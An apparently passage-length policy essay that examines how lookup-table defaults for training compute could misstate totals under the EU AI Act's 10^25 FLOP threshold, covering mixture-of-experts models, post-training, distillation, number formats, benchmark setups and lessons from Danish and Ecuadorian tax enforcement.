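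A default of 52% would still miss some large runs. If a cluster could have performed 1.8×10^25 operations and achieved 60% utilisation, the true total is 1.08×10^25, but the default gives 9.4×10^24. The carbon defaults follow the principle that nobody should gain from a default below the real value. To apply it here, the regulator would have to assume the highest plausible utilisation, which is about 60% in the range Erben and colleagues give for language models. Many developers below the threshold would then need to report their measured utilisation instead to show that they have no duty to notify. This should cost a company that already tracks how efficiently its chips run very little compared with the €30,000 or more a year that a small steel importer might spend.

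## What a default would hide about training compute

Assuming the highest plausible utilisation protects a regulator against an error in one term of the calculation, but a lookup table replaces nearly all the terms with assumptions. If its rows are model sizes, the regulator has to assume how much data developers use and how much computing they do after the main training run. If its rows are chip-hours, it has to assume how fast the chips ran and what they were used for. These assumptions can be wrong by a factor of ten or more and can make the total too high or too low.

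Parameter count alone is a poor guide to training compute, even for small models. Of the eight models that the European Commission used to justify its 10^23 threshold, the largest has 3.8 billion parameters but took the least compute, 7.5×10^22 FLOP, because its developer trained it on only 3.3 trillion tokens. The smallest has 600 million parameters but took about 1.7 times as much compute, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. The Commission's highest estimate for the eight is almost nine times its lowest. A table would therefore also need a column for training tokens.

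### Models that use only some of their parameters

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which most parameters belong to groups called experts and each token passes through only a few of these groups. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 384 experts in each layer and sends each token through six of them, plus one additional expert that every token uses. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token, so Erben and colleagues count only the active parameters in the formula 6 × P × D. The Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, but it offers the formula only for "some dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token.

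The table below applies the formula both ways to three DeepSeek models. The inputs for V3 come from *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of language models. The inputs for the two newer models come from DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training tokens | FLOP by active parameters | FLOP by total parameters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
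| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3×10^24 | 6.0×10^25 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 284 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5×10^24 | 5.5×10^25 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 9.7×10^24 | 3.2×10^26 | 33 |

All three models are below 10^25 FLOP when compute is estimated from active parameters and above it when estimated from total parameters, which also put V4-Pro above the American threshold of 10^26. A standard correction wouldn't solve the problem. Dividing every total-parameter estimate by 18 would correct the figure for V3, but it would leave V4-Pro at about 1.8×10^25, still above the European threshold. It would also lower the figure for Llama 3.1, which uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, from 3.8×10^25 to 2.1×10^24, and Meta would have nothing to notify.

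If the regulator asked for active parameters instead, a developer would enter those and its training tokens, which are all the formula needs. The table would then save the developer only a multiplication.

V4-Pro's main training run is just 3% below the European threshold, so even a small omission matters. Training on about a trillion more tokens would close the gap. The formula leaves out attention, the work of relating the tokens in a passage to one another, and including it might close the gap too. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), attention takes as much computation as a model's feed-forward layers, which hold most of its parameters, once passages are about three times as long as the model's width (the number of values that represent each token). V4-Pro has a width of 7,168, so ordinary attention would reach that point at about 21,500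 tokens. DeepSeek trained it on passages of up to a million tokens, but used a compressed form of attention that needs far less computation. A table would need a separate adjustment for that design, and probably for later designs too.

### Reinforcement learning and generated data

Model size and training tokens describe the main training run, called pre-training. Developers then improve the model in further stages, called post-training. The most important of these is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Compute estimates in a table that covers only pre-training will be too low, and the error has grown as developers have used more compute for post-training.

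Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on example answers took about 1% as much compute as pre-training. They estimate that post-training took about 20% of the total compute for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025. More recently, the software company Cursor disclosed that reinforcement learning for its coding model Composer 1.5 took more compute than pre-training the base model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026).

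Suppose a model takes 8.5×10^24 FLOP to pre-train. Its total training compute would be 8.6×10^24 FLOP with Llama's ratio of later training to pre-training, 1.06×10^25 with R1's, and more than 1.7×10^25 with Composer's. A table of pre-training compute would show 8.5×10^24 in each case.

Digital Applied also claims that post-training now exceeds pre-training at the leading laboratories, but one company's disclosure can't support a claim that broad. The shift toward post-training is less controversial. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes little progress in scaling pre-training since GPT-4 and a shift to large amounts of reinforcement learning. The industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) likewise report that laboratories are concentrating on scaling this stage. But Epoch AI warns that the data on it is thin, so a regulator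 would have little basis for choosing a standard percentage.

Developers also train on synthetic data, meaning examples generated by a model. For the 10^25 threshold, the Commission counts the compute used to generate this data, unless the data is publicly accessible. This includes discarded examples, so if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts toward the total.

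The effect can be large. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. Suppose the same model does both, the samples are equally long, and the developer generates n samples for each one it keeps. The compute for this stage is then

(6 + 2n) / 6 = 1 + n/3

times the amount that the formula gives for the kept samples alone. If the developer keeps every sample, the true figure is 1.3 times as high. If it keeps one in ten, as in the Commission's example, the figure is 4.3 times as high, and if it keeps one in a hundred, 34 times. Erben and colleagues conclude that because this rate varies so much, no consistent figure for compute per sample is possible.

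AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. Searching for each move took about 5.4×10^13 FLOP, while training on the move took only about 10^11. A table based on the number of training examples would have missed more than 99% of the compute. AlphaGo Zero is not a general-purpose model, and language models do not usually search so heavily, but reinforcement learning also involves generating a lot of data and then learning from it.

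Experts do not agree on how to count the compute used to generate synthetic data. Erben and colleagues would leave it out if another developer could reuse the data, because such data is much like an ordinary dataset. The Commission includes this compute but exempts public data, so a developer could lower its total by publishing the dataset. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. One model can therefore have two correct totals, one for the 10^23 threshold and a higher one for the 10^25 threshold, and a single default could not serve for both.

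In a table of chip-hours, reinforcement learning causes the opposite error. The model spends much of this stage generating attempts, which makes poor use of the chips' speed. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes 5% to 20% utilisation for reinforcement learning, compared with 15% to 35% for pre-training. A default of 50% would overstate reinforcement learning compute by a factor of 2.5 to 10.

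### Distillation from specialist models

DeepSeek did much of its reinforcement learning for V4 on models other than the final one. It trained a specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, first with fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. It then distilled more than ten of these specialists into a single final model, which generated its own answers and learned to match the specialists' output. This distillation replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage that DeepSeek had used for its previous model.

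The Commission does not require developers to count the compute used to train parent models for distillation. Read literally, this exempts all the specialists' reinforcement learning, even though its purpose was to develop skills for the final model. The compute for updating the final model still counts. If DeepSeek had instead averaged the specialists' parameters into one model, it would have had to count the compute used to train them.

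Suppose that ten specialists took 2×10^23 FLOP each, on top of the 9.7×10^24 FLOP for V4-Pro's pre-training. If DeepSeek averaged the specialists, the total would be 1.17×10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. If it used distillation instead, the 2×10^24 FLOP for the specialists would not count, and DeepSeek would add only the compute for the distillation itself to the pre-training figure.

The exemption is defensible because many developers distil from another company's model and cannot know how much compute its training took. That reason is much weaker when the developer trained the teacher models itself and has the logs. Either way, a developer that carefully calculates its own figure under the European rules will leave out the teachers' compute, just as a table of defaults would.

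### Work on the chips that does not count

The Commission also excludes model evaluations, safety testing, exploratory research, and failed experiments in generating data. It excludes recalculating intermediate results from the forward pass as well. The backward pass uses these results, but storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them.

*Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) distinguishes the operations that training requires in principle from those the chips perform. If a developer repeats the whole forward pass, the chips perform eight operations per parameter for each token instead of six, a third more. The paper's more selective method repeats only part of the attention calculation, which increases the work by a fraction of roughly s/6h, where s is the length of the passages and h is the model's width. For passages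 of 4,096 tokens and a width of 8,192, the increase is about 8%.

Suppose a training run uses 10^25 operations that count toward the declared figure. Repeating every forward pass adds 3.3×10^24, and evaluations and failed experiments on the same cluster add another 1.7×10^24. The chips perform 1.5×10^25 operations in total, but the developer can correctly declare 10^25. An inspector who compared the declaration with the chips' activity would find 50% more operations than declared.

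A default for utilisation can be wrong in the same way. Only two-thirds of these chips' activity counts towards the declared total, so if they ran at 50% of their peak speed, the utilisation for the declaration is about 33%. A regulator could correctly set its default at the speed of a typical cluster and still overstate the declared total by half.

Developers themselves have to choose which computation to count. *Innata-0* (2026), a technical report whose system includes a video generator, gives two utilisation figures for the same stretch of training: 25.3% of peak speed for the main model alone, and 31.0% with a second, fixed model that processes the video. The Commission excludes the compute for *training* such auxiliary models, but this one was only running, so a developer could probably defend either figure. The higher figure is 23% above the lower, and that difference alone would use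 up most of the Commission's 30% margin. Both figures are also estimates from a formula, based on a sample of one chip's work.

Records of a developer's entire chip use would be much further from the right total. Epoch AI reports that final training runs account for a minority of what AI companies spend on compute for research and development. If a regulator prefilled a developer's form with all the chip-hours a cloud provider had billed, the figure could easily be more than twice the compute used for the final run.

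### Low-precision arithmetic

A chip's peak speed depends on the number format, so a table of chip-hours would need a separate column for each format. DeepSeek trained V3 partly in 8-bit (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). The training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, which has a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second.

At 50% utilisation, those hours come to 5.0×10^24 FLOP with the 16-bit peak and 9.9×10^24 with an 8-bit peak twice as high. The formula based on active parameters gives 3.3×10^24. The comparison isn't exact, because the chip-hours also cover post-training, but the 8-bit estimate is about three times the formula's result and less than 1% below the European threshold. To match the formula, utilisation would have to be about 33% of the 16-bit peak or 17% of the 8-bit peak. A regulator that applied a typical utilisation from 16-bit training to the 8-bit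 peak would roughly double the estimate.

The right number format can be hard to identify. In post-training, DeepSeek converted most of V4's parameters to 4-bit numbers, then converted them back to 8-bit for the training calculations. When the model was only generating text for reinforcement learning, it used the 4-bit numbers directly. On current chips, multiplying 4-bit by 8-bit numbers has the same peak speed as multiplying 8-bit numbers together. A form that asked only for the model's number format could therefore lead DeepSeek to use the wrong peak speed.

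In a more extreme example, Erben and colleagues suggest that the factor of 6 in the formula could fall to as little as 0.16 for large BitNet models. BitNet is an experimental design that stores each parameter in a single bit and replaces most of the usual multiplications with simpler operations. A model that the usual formula puts at 10^25 FLOP would then total only 2.7×10^23.

However, the 0.16 measures energy. A multiplication and an addition together take 7.66 picojoules in an ordinary 16-bit model and 0.20 in BitNet, about 38 times less. Dividing 6 by 38 gives 0.16. The number of operations falls much less, because multiplications make up only about half of the six, and removing them all would still leave about three. If the Commission put 0.16 in a table, the table would understate the number of operations by a factor of at least 19. Erben and colleagues themselves recommend counting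 the operations actually performed.

A developer of such a model might have a better argument for a low figure. If the remaining additions use whole numbers, they arguably don't count towards the European threshold, though they would count towards New York's.

### What only a default hides

Even a carefully calculated total doesn't show how a developer used the compute. A declared figure of 9.7×10^24 FLOP doesn't reveal how heavily the model relied on reinforcement learning, or whether its developer trained ten teachers first. To find out, a regulator has to ask for a breakdown. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend that companies track how they divide compute among different uses and that governments develop ways to collect this information confidentially. Their aim is to monitor how far AI is automating AI research, but the same breakdown would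 help regulators interpret a training total. If the form had a prefilled total and blank lines for the breakdown, developers might neglect the blank lines, as Finnish taxpayers did.

A default also hides how a particular run differs from the typical one. To calculate its own figure, a developer must establish how many parameters were active, which number format it used, how efficiently the chips ran and how many samples it discarded. Besides the documentation the Commission already expects, Erben and colleagues would have developers keep the specifications of the cluster for each stage, the measured efficiency, the training time and the model's design. An inspector who doubts the total can then check each input separately. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, the inspector could soon tell whether an estimate of 9.9×10^24 came from a wrong utilisation figure or from a great deal of extra computation.

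A developer that copies its total from a table only has to record which row it used. Most large developers would still keep logs for their own purposes, but nothing would connect those logs to the declared figure. The regulator could require users of the table to keep the same records as everyone else, but this would remove much of the saving that makes a table attractive.

A developer that calculates its own training compute may still keep poor records. Erben and colleagues point out that a total based on chip-hours combines all the work on the chips and cannot be broken down by training technique afterwards. A developer could also multiply four rough numbers and call the result an estimate, but it would still have committed itself to those numbers, which an inspector could compare with the cluster's logs.

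### The models behind the table

A regulator needs examples of real training runs to build a table, but developers publish few. Erben and colleagues describe reporting training compute as unusual. They found in 2025 that, of the companies that had recently released reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute. The decline is hard to date precisely. Meta published a detailed account of Llama 3.1 in 2024, and DeepSeek still gave parameter and token counts in 2026, so the missing figures are mainly for closed models.

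Researchers can fill some of the gaps with estimates. When Epoch AI looked for models above 10^25 FLOP, it had to infer the compute for several of them from test scores or user ratings because developers had disclosed so little. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which xAI had released a year earlier, as the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. It also put the growth in training compute for leading language models at roughly fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest run would have reached about 2.5×10^27 FLOP by then. Either growth had slowed or the public record no longer included the largest runs.

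The regulator couldn't safely extend an old table by assuming steady growth, because newer models don't always take more compute. In a September 2025 article listed on its *AI software progress* page, Epoch AI explained why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

A table of default estimates based on public figures would rely mostly on older models and open ones. The older models used too little reinforcement learning to represent current ones, and the open models may differ from closed ones in ways that outsiders cannot measure. DeepSeek considers V4-Pro's reasoning to be three to six months behind the leading closed models, but nobody can work out those models' training compute from that estimate.

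The notifications the Commission receives are a better source, but they cover only models above 10^25 FLOP. The Commission would therefore have few examples from just below the threshold, where a table would need to be most accurate. It would also need developers to keep calculating their own figures, because if most of them adopted the default, there would be hardly any new measurements for updating it.

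## What a default would hide about capability

A table could list the correct training compute for every developer's model without showing what any of those models can do. European law already has a default for capability. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", unless its developer shows otherwise. The threshold can misclassify models on either side. A developer can contest the presumption for a model above it, and the Commission can apply the same classification to a model below it.

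### Contesting the presumption

Compute is only a stand-in for a direct test of capability. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the Act calls for evaluating capability with technical tools, including benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a common scoring method). The Commission can specify those tools in secondary legislation. Until it does, a newly trained model can trigger the presumption only by passing 10^25 FLOP.

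A developer that disputes the presumption submits its arguments with its notification. It bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission asks what capabilities the model has, or is expected to have, when training ends, including actual or forecast benchmark results. It also strongly advises the developer to describe the model's design, parameters, training examples, data selection and training techniques, and the tools the model will probably use. A developer that had taken its compute total from a lookup table would still need its own records for most of this.

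A notified model is compared with the most advanced models at the time of notification, and the Commission expects those to become more capable. Llama 3.1, which took about 4×10^25 FLOP to train, was close to the leading models in 2024. A developer that notified a model with the same abilities today would probably have a good case.

The Commission also considers how far training compute exceeds the threshold, so an error in the declared figure can matter here too. Suppose a run achieved 40% utilisation and took 1.2×10^25 FLOP. With a default utilisation of 50%, the developer would declare 1.5×10^25 FLOP and make its model look slightly more advanced than it is.

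Safety measures are not grounds for an exemption. A developer might train its model to refuse questions about pathogens and restrict who can use it, but the Commission would still class the model as posing systemic risk. The developer can use these measures to fulfil its duty to reduce that risk. If the measures exempted the developer, it would no longer have a duty to maintain them.

Contesting the presumption also doesn't suspend the developer's duties, which apply from the moment the model meets the condition until the Commission tells the developer that it accepts the arguments. After that, the developer must notify again if the facts change substantially or if important information proves to be wrong. A developer with a leading model has nothing to gain from this procedure, which mainly suits a company that used a great deal of compute to train a mediocre model.

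### Designating a model below the threshold

Errors are harder to correct when a model is more capable than its compute suggests, because the developer has no reason to point this out. The European Commission can designate such a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. It uses criteria in an annex to the Act to judge whether the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. The Commission's preliminary view, given in an official FAQ, is that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models that power AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

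The developer's duties start when it learns of the decision. It can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the developer should have notified and didn't, its duties date back to when the model crossed the threshold.

To use this power, the Commission has to know that the model exists and is unusually capable. DeepSeek published enough about V4-Pro for anyone to estimate its pre-training compute at 9.7×10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. A more secretive company with a similar model would not have to notify the Commission, which might then have only public test scores to judge the model by.

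Both procedures remain in force. The European Commission's *Article 52*, an official page with the Act's text as of 27 July 2026, still includes the right to contest the classification. It is unclear whether any developer overturned the presumption in 2026, or whether the Commission designated a model below the threshold. Article 52, in the copy published by the German data protection firm DATUREX, requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, so a designated model should appear there. A successful challenge would be much harder to spot, because the model would be missing from the list, like one that had never reached 10^25 FLOP.

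### The falling compute cost of a capability

The presumption is based on a real pattern. Researchers have found that language models improve fairly predictably as developers train them with more compute. But developers also keep finding ways to get the same result with less. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, expresses a model's overall capability as effective compute:

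E = M × C

where C is training compute and M is the compute multiplier, the combined gain from better algorithms and designs. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given result, M doubles. A model trained with 5×10^24 FLOP by the new method then has the same effective compute as a model trained with 10^25 by the old one, although only the second is at the legal threshold.

Estimates of how fast the multiplier grows are rough. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. A capability that took 10^25 FLOP when the AI Act became law in mid-2024 would take about 7×10^23 at the end of 2026 by Epoch AI's rate and 3×10^23 by Amodei's. Both amounts are far below the Act's threshold for systemic risk.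 But these rates are averages, and a small, efficient model may match an older one on some tasks and be clearly worse on others.

Models with very different amounts of pre-training compute can get similar test scores. DeepSeek's V4-Pro took nearly four times as much compute to pre-train as its V4-Flash. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles, ARC Prize's *Results* page lists an August 2026 version of V4-Pro at 61.3% and a July version of V4-Flash at 61.4%. On an easier test from the same series, V4-Pro scored 90.5% and V4-Flash scored 89.0%. These tests cover only one type of puzzle, and DeepSeek may have given the two models different amounts of later training. Still, a regulator that knew only the pre-training totals would have expected a wider gap.

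A small amount of training at the end can also improve a model out of proportion to the compute it uses. Erben and colleagues give the example of Tülu, a model built on Llama, in which a late training step of about 5×10^20 FLOP raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. The underlying model had taken about 4×10^25 FLOP, so the step added roughly one part in 80,000. It would disappear if the developer rounded its total to two significant figures, and the Commission's 30% margin on that total is 24,000 times as large as the step.

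The example shows that two models with the same declared total can differ in capability because of a step that no compute figure would reveal, whether the developer calculated the figure or took it from a table. It doesn't show that pre-training compute is unimportant, since the gain is a modest three points and late training probably draws out abilities that the model acquired during pre-training.

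### Computation spent on answering

Training compute also leaves out the computation a model does when someone uses it. Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and longer reasoning often improves their results on hard problems. Erben and colleagues say the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened partly because of this reasoning, synthetic data, and training in which a model plays against itself.

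V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token, so it needs about 9.8×10^10 FLOP to generate one, ignoring the extra work for long passages. An answer with 1,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 10^14 FLOP, and one with 100,000 tokens takes about 10^16, or about a billionth of the model's pre-training compute. This compute doesn't count towards the training total unless the developer later trains a model on the answers.

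Reasoning effort can have a large effect on a test score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for one model at six levels of reasoning effort. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games, and the score reflects how efficiently the model plays compared with people who tried the same ones.

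| Reasoning effort | Score, standard setup | Total cost, standard setup | Score, OpenAI-adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% |

On the standard setup, the score rises from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort, with no change in training compute. The model did better with no reasoning than with a little, so the score doesn't rise steadily with effort. Maximum effort also cost the least in total, perhaps because the model wasted fewer moves. A regulator therefore couldn't correct a training figure by adding a standard amount for computation during use.

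### Which score a developer could declare

The two setups differ in what the model retains. The standard one keeps only the notes the model writes for itself. The adapted one also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long sessions so the model can reuse earlier work. These changes raised GPT-6 Astra's best score from 62.7% to 99.9%. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% in November 2026 with an adapted setup and 70.3% on the standard one.

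OpenAI had argued for the change before GPT-6 came out. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that its older model GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when the company turned on the same two features, which it already used in its own products. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI argues that a benchmark always measures a model together with the software around it. ARC Prize replied that fair comparisons need a common setup without any company's special settings. It has since decided to report both scores.

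The European definition of high-impact capabilities gives a regulator reason to want scores from both the common setup and the adapted one. Judging whether a model's capabilities "match or exceed" those of others means comparing models, which is easiest on a common setup. But the risks depend on what people can do with a model in practice, and the adapted setup is probably the better guide to that.

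Comparing a score from the standard setup with one from the adapted setup can badly mislead. ARC Prize's results page lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, without labelling the setup. The first score comes from the standard setup and the second from the adapted one. On the standard setup alone, the score rose from about 8% to 63%, still a remarkable improvement in two months, but much of the apparent jump came from the change of setup.

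A developer contesting the presumption has an incentive to choose the lower score. If the Commission's form asked only for an ARC-AGI-3 result, OpenAI could truthfully enter anything from 17.5% to 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra. The Commission could prevent this by prescribing a default setup, which would work like an official value for utilisation. All developers would then file comparable scores, but those scores would understate the capability of any model that performs much better with its own software. The Commission could mostly solve this problem by also asking for the best score the developer has observed and the settings that produced it.

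### Faster progress without faster growth in compute

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the clearest recent evidence that capability gains can speed up without a matching change in training compute. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had access to benchmark scores for Anthropic's unreleased models, internal training data and the company's researchers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) sets out the main findings. Most of the team judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It thought AI's help with research accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October 2026.

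METR's main estimate, based on an index that combines many benchmarks, was that the rate of improvement had risen to 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains what doubling the pace of progress would require. If training compute and the compute multiplier each grow threefold a year, effective compute grows ninefold. If progress becomes twice as fast, effective compute grows ninefold every six months, or 81-fold a year. With training compute still growing threefold, the multiplier has to grow 27-fold. A capability that took 10^25 FLOP at the start of the year would then take about 3.7×10^23 a year later, compared with 3.3×10^24 at the old pace. These growth rates are illustrative, and nobody knows whether the faster pace will last. But at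 that pace, a lookup table of typical compute for a given capability would go out of date much sooner.

The assessment also gives an example of how a company's own statement about capability can mislead near a threshold. In its public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

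METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also concludes that the public report understated the acceleration, and that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The small gap between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the earlier pace of progress, just as the difference between 9.9×10^24 and 10^25 FLOP matters under the AI Act. In early November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra thought Anthropic had already met it, based on her reading of the policy and METR's assessment.

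Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other companies speed up. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers an earlier Anthropic report, from February, which judged the company's models' capability mainly from a survey of 16 employees because the models had already reached the top of most tests of autonomy. METR's research suggests that people answering such surveys are often poorly calibrated. A self-declared capability figure can therefore rest on much weaker evidence than a self-calculated compute figure, which at least comes from quantities in a developer's logs.

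### The dispute over the threshold

When the EU chose 10^25 FLOP as its threshold, few models had used that much compute. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30. Erben and colleagues think a compute threshold works best when it picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so by that standard the threshold is already too low. Bertuzzi reported that by April 2026 experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it. The Commission has the power to update the threshold and to add benchmarks.

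The argument for raising the threshold follows from the Act's definition, which compares a model with the most advanced ones of its time. As leading models use more training compute, a fixed threshold covers more models that are no longer among the most advanced, and each of their developers must then comply or contest the presumption separately. The argument against raising it is that a model able to help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous whether or not better models exist, and the compute needed to train such a model keeps falling.

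A single compute threshold cannot both keep up with the leading models and continue to cover models with the original level of capability, because the first aim requires raising it and the second requires lowering it. Suppose the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI gives for leading language models, while the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. After two years, a threshold that started at 10^25 FLOP would have to rise to 2.5×10^26 to meet the first aim and fall to 1.1×10^24 to meet the second. The gap between the two figures would grow fifteenfold every year.

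Capability tests are an appealing alternative because they measure something much closer to what worries legislators. A further study for the Joint Research Centre, listed by Erben and colleagues, proposes a method for identifying high-impact capabilities. But tests stop separating the best models once several of them get nearly everything right. Ten of the models on ARC Prize's results page have the same score, 98.5%, on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest test in the series. A regulator would have to replace its tests frequently, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world, so even a perfect score reveals little about a model's knowledge of other subjects,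 such as biology.

A more basic problem is that capability can't be fully tested until a model is finished, whereas a developer can estimate compute in advance. Erben and colleagues defend compute mainly for this reason. They add that outsiders may be able to check it without seeing the company's technical secrets, and that it rises with cost, so a compute threshold focuses regulation on the companies best able to bear it. They consider the alternatives worse on these points, though they accept that the link between compute and capability is imperfect and recommend regular reviews of the threshold.

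Compute is therefore most convincing as a first filter, followed by tests once there is a model to examine. It is better for the filter to catch too many models than to miss a capable one, because a developer can contest the presumption with test results, whereas the Commission has to discover a missed model without a notification. If a default puts a run of 1.2×10^25 FLOP at 9×10^24, the Commission has an inaccurate total and never receives the notification from which it would have learned of the model before training ended.

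## Checking declared figures against independent records

The Commission needs evidence from someone other than the developer to find unreported models and declared compute totals that are too low. Tax authorities routinely get such evidence from employers and banks, and they use it both to prefill returns and to check what taxpayers file. A prefilled figure is only as accurate as the third-party record it comes from. For AI training, the most likely records are cloud bills, chip sales, electricity readings and data-centre logs.

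### Income with and without a third-party record

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, measured how much these records matter. In a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers, the tax agency thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

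The working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* puts evasion at 0.3% for income that a third party also reports and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reports. About 95% of income is in the first category. Out of every 1,000 kroner, 950 have a third-party record, and people fail to declare about 3 of them. The other 50 have no such record, and people fail to declare about 18 of them, which is nearly nine-tenths of all the evasion.

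The agency chose whom to audit at random, but whether a person's income had an independent record was not random. Self-employed people have more unrecorded income than employees and may differ from them in other ways. Still, differences in character alone can't easily explain a gap this large. The 37% may also be too low, because auditors can miss income that left no trace.

Employers are good sources partly because they deduct wages from their own profits, and so gain little by understating them. A developer that works out its training compute from its own logs is like a Danish taxpayer with income that no one else reports. This doesn't mean developers leave out a third of their compute, since they are few, conspicuous and liable to large fines. But we can't infer from the high accuracy of Danish wage figures that a default with no outside record to support it is accurate too.

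### What Ecuadorian firms did about a revenue gap

Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, studied what happens when a tax authority has outside records for only part of a return. Ecuador's tax office could estimate a firm's revenue from its customers' purchase reports, card payments, customs data and bank records. In 24% of company tax filings, the declared revenue was lower than this estimate. In 2011 and 2012, the office sent almost 8,000 notices to firms with such a gap, asking them to file an amended return.

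Only 10% to 20% of the firms did so. Some notices never arrived, but most firms simply didn't respond, and legal constraints made it hard for the office to prosecute them.

The firms that amended their returns declared much more revenue, but they also raised their declared costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar. Ecuadorian firms had to give 15% of their profit to employees and pay 25% tax on the rest, so an extra dollar of profit would have brought in about 21 cents of tax. After the extra costs were deducted, each extra dollar of declared revenue brought in less than one cent of tax.

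Some of those costs may have been real. The tax office was more suspicious of firms with low profits relative to their revenue, so a firm that hid revenue had a reason to leave out costs too. But Carrillo and colleagues doubt that the firms were mostly correcting honest mistakes. More than half of the notices concerned gaps of over $50,000, and firms tended to add costs that were hard to verify, most often under "Other Administrative Costs".

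The first notices told firms only that there was a gap, and firms then declared 36 cents of each missing dollar. Later notices stated the tax office's revenue estimate, and firms declared 93 cents. Of the firms that amended their returns after seeing the estimate, more than a third declared exactly that amount, although it was usually too low because the office's records were incomplete. A regulator that has its own estimate of a model's training compute should therefore get the developer's figure before revealing its own.

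When authorities check one line of a return, misreporting can move to the lines they don't check. Suppose a cloud bill confirms that a developer used 10,000 H100 chips for 25 days. The bill doesn't show utilisation, so even assuming 16-bit arithmetic, the total could be anywhere from 4.3×10^24 FLOP at 20% utilisation to 1.28×10^25 at 60%. If the Commission began checking bills, it would need evidence on utilisation, number format and the purpose of the work at the same time. In a policy brief on the study, Carrillo and colleagues conclude that third-party reporting becomes more useful as it covers more transactions and as authorities get better at checking the rest.

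### Who could play the employer's part

No single company knows a developer's training compute in the way an employer knows a worker's wages. Several hold a piece of it.

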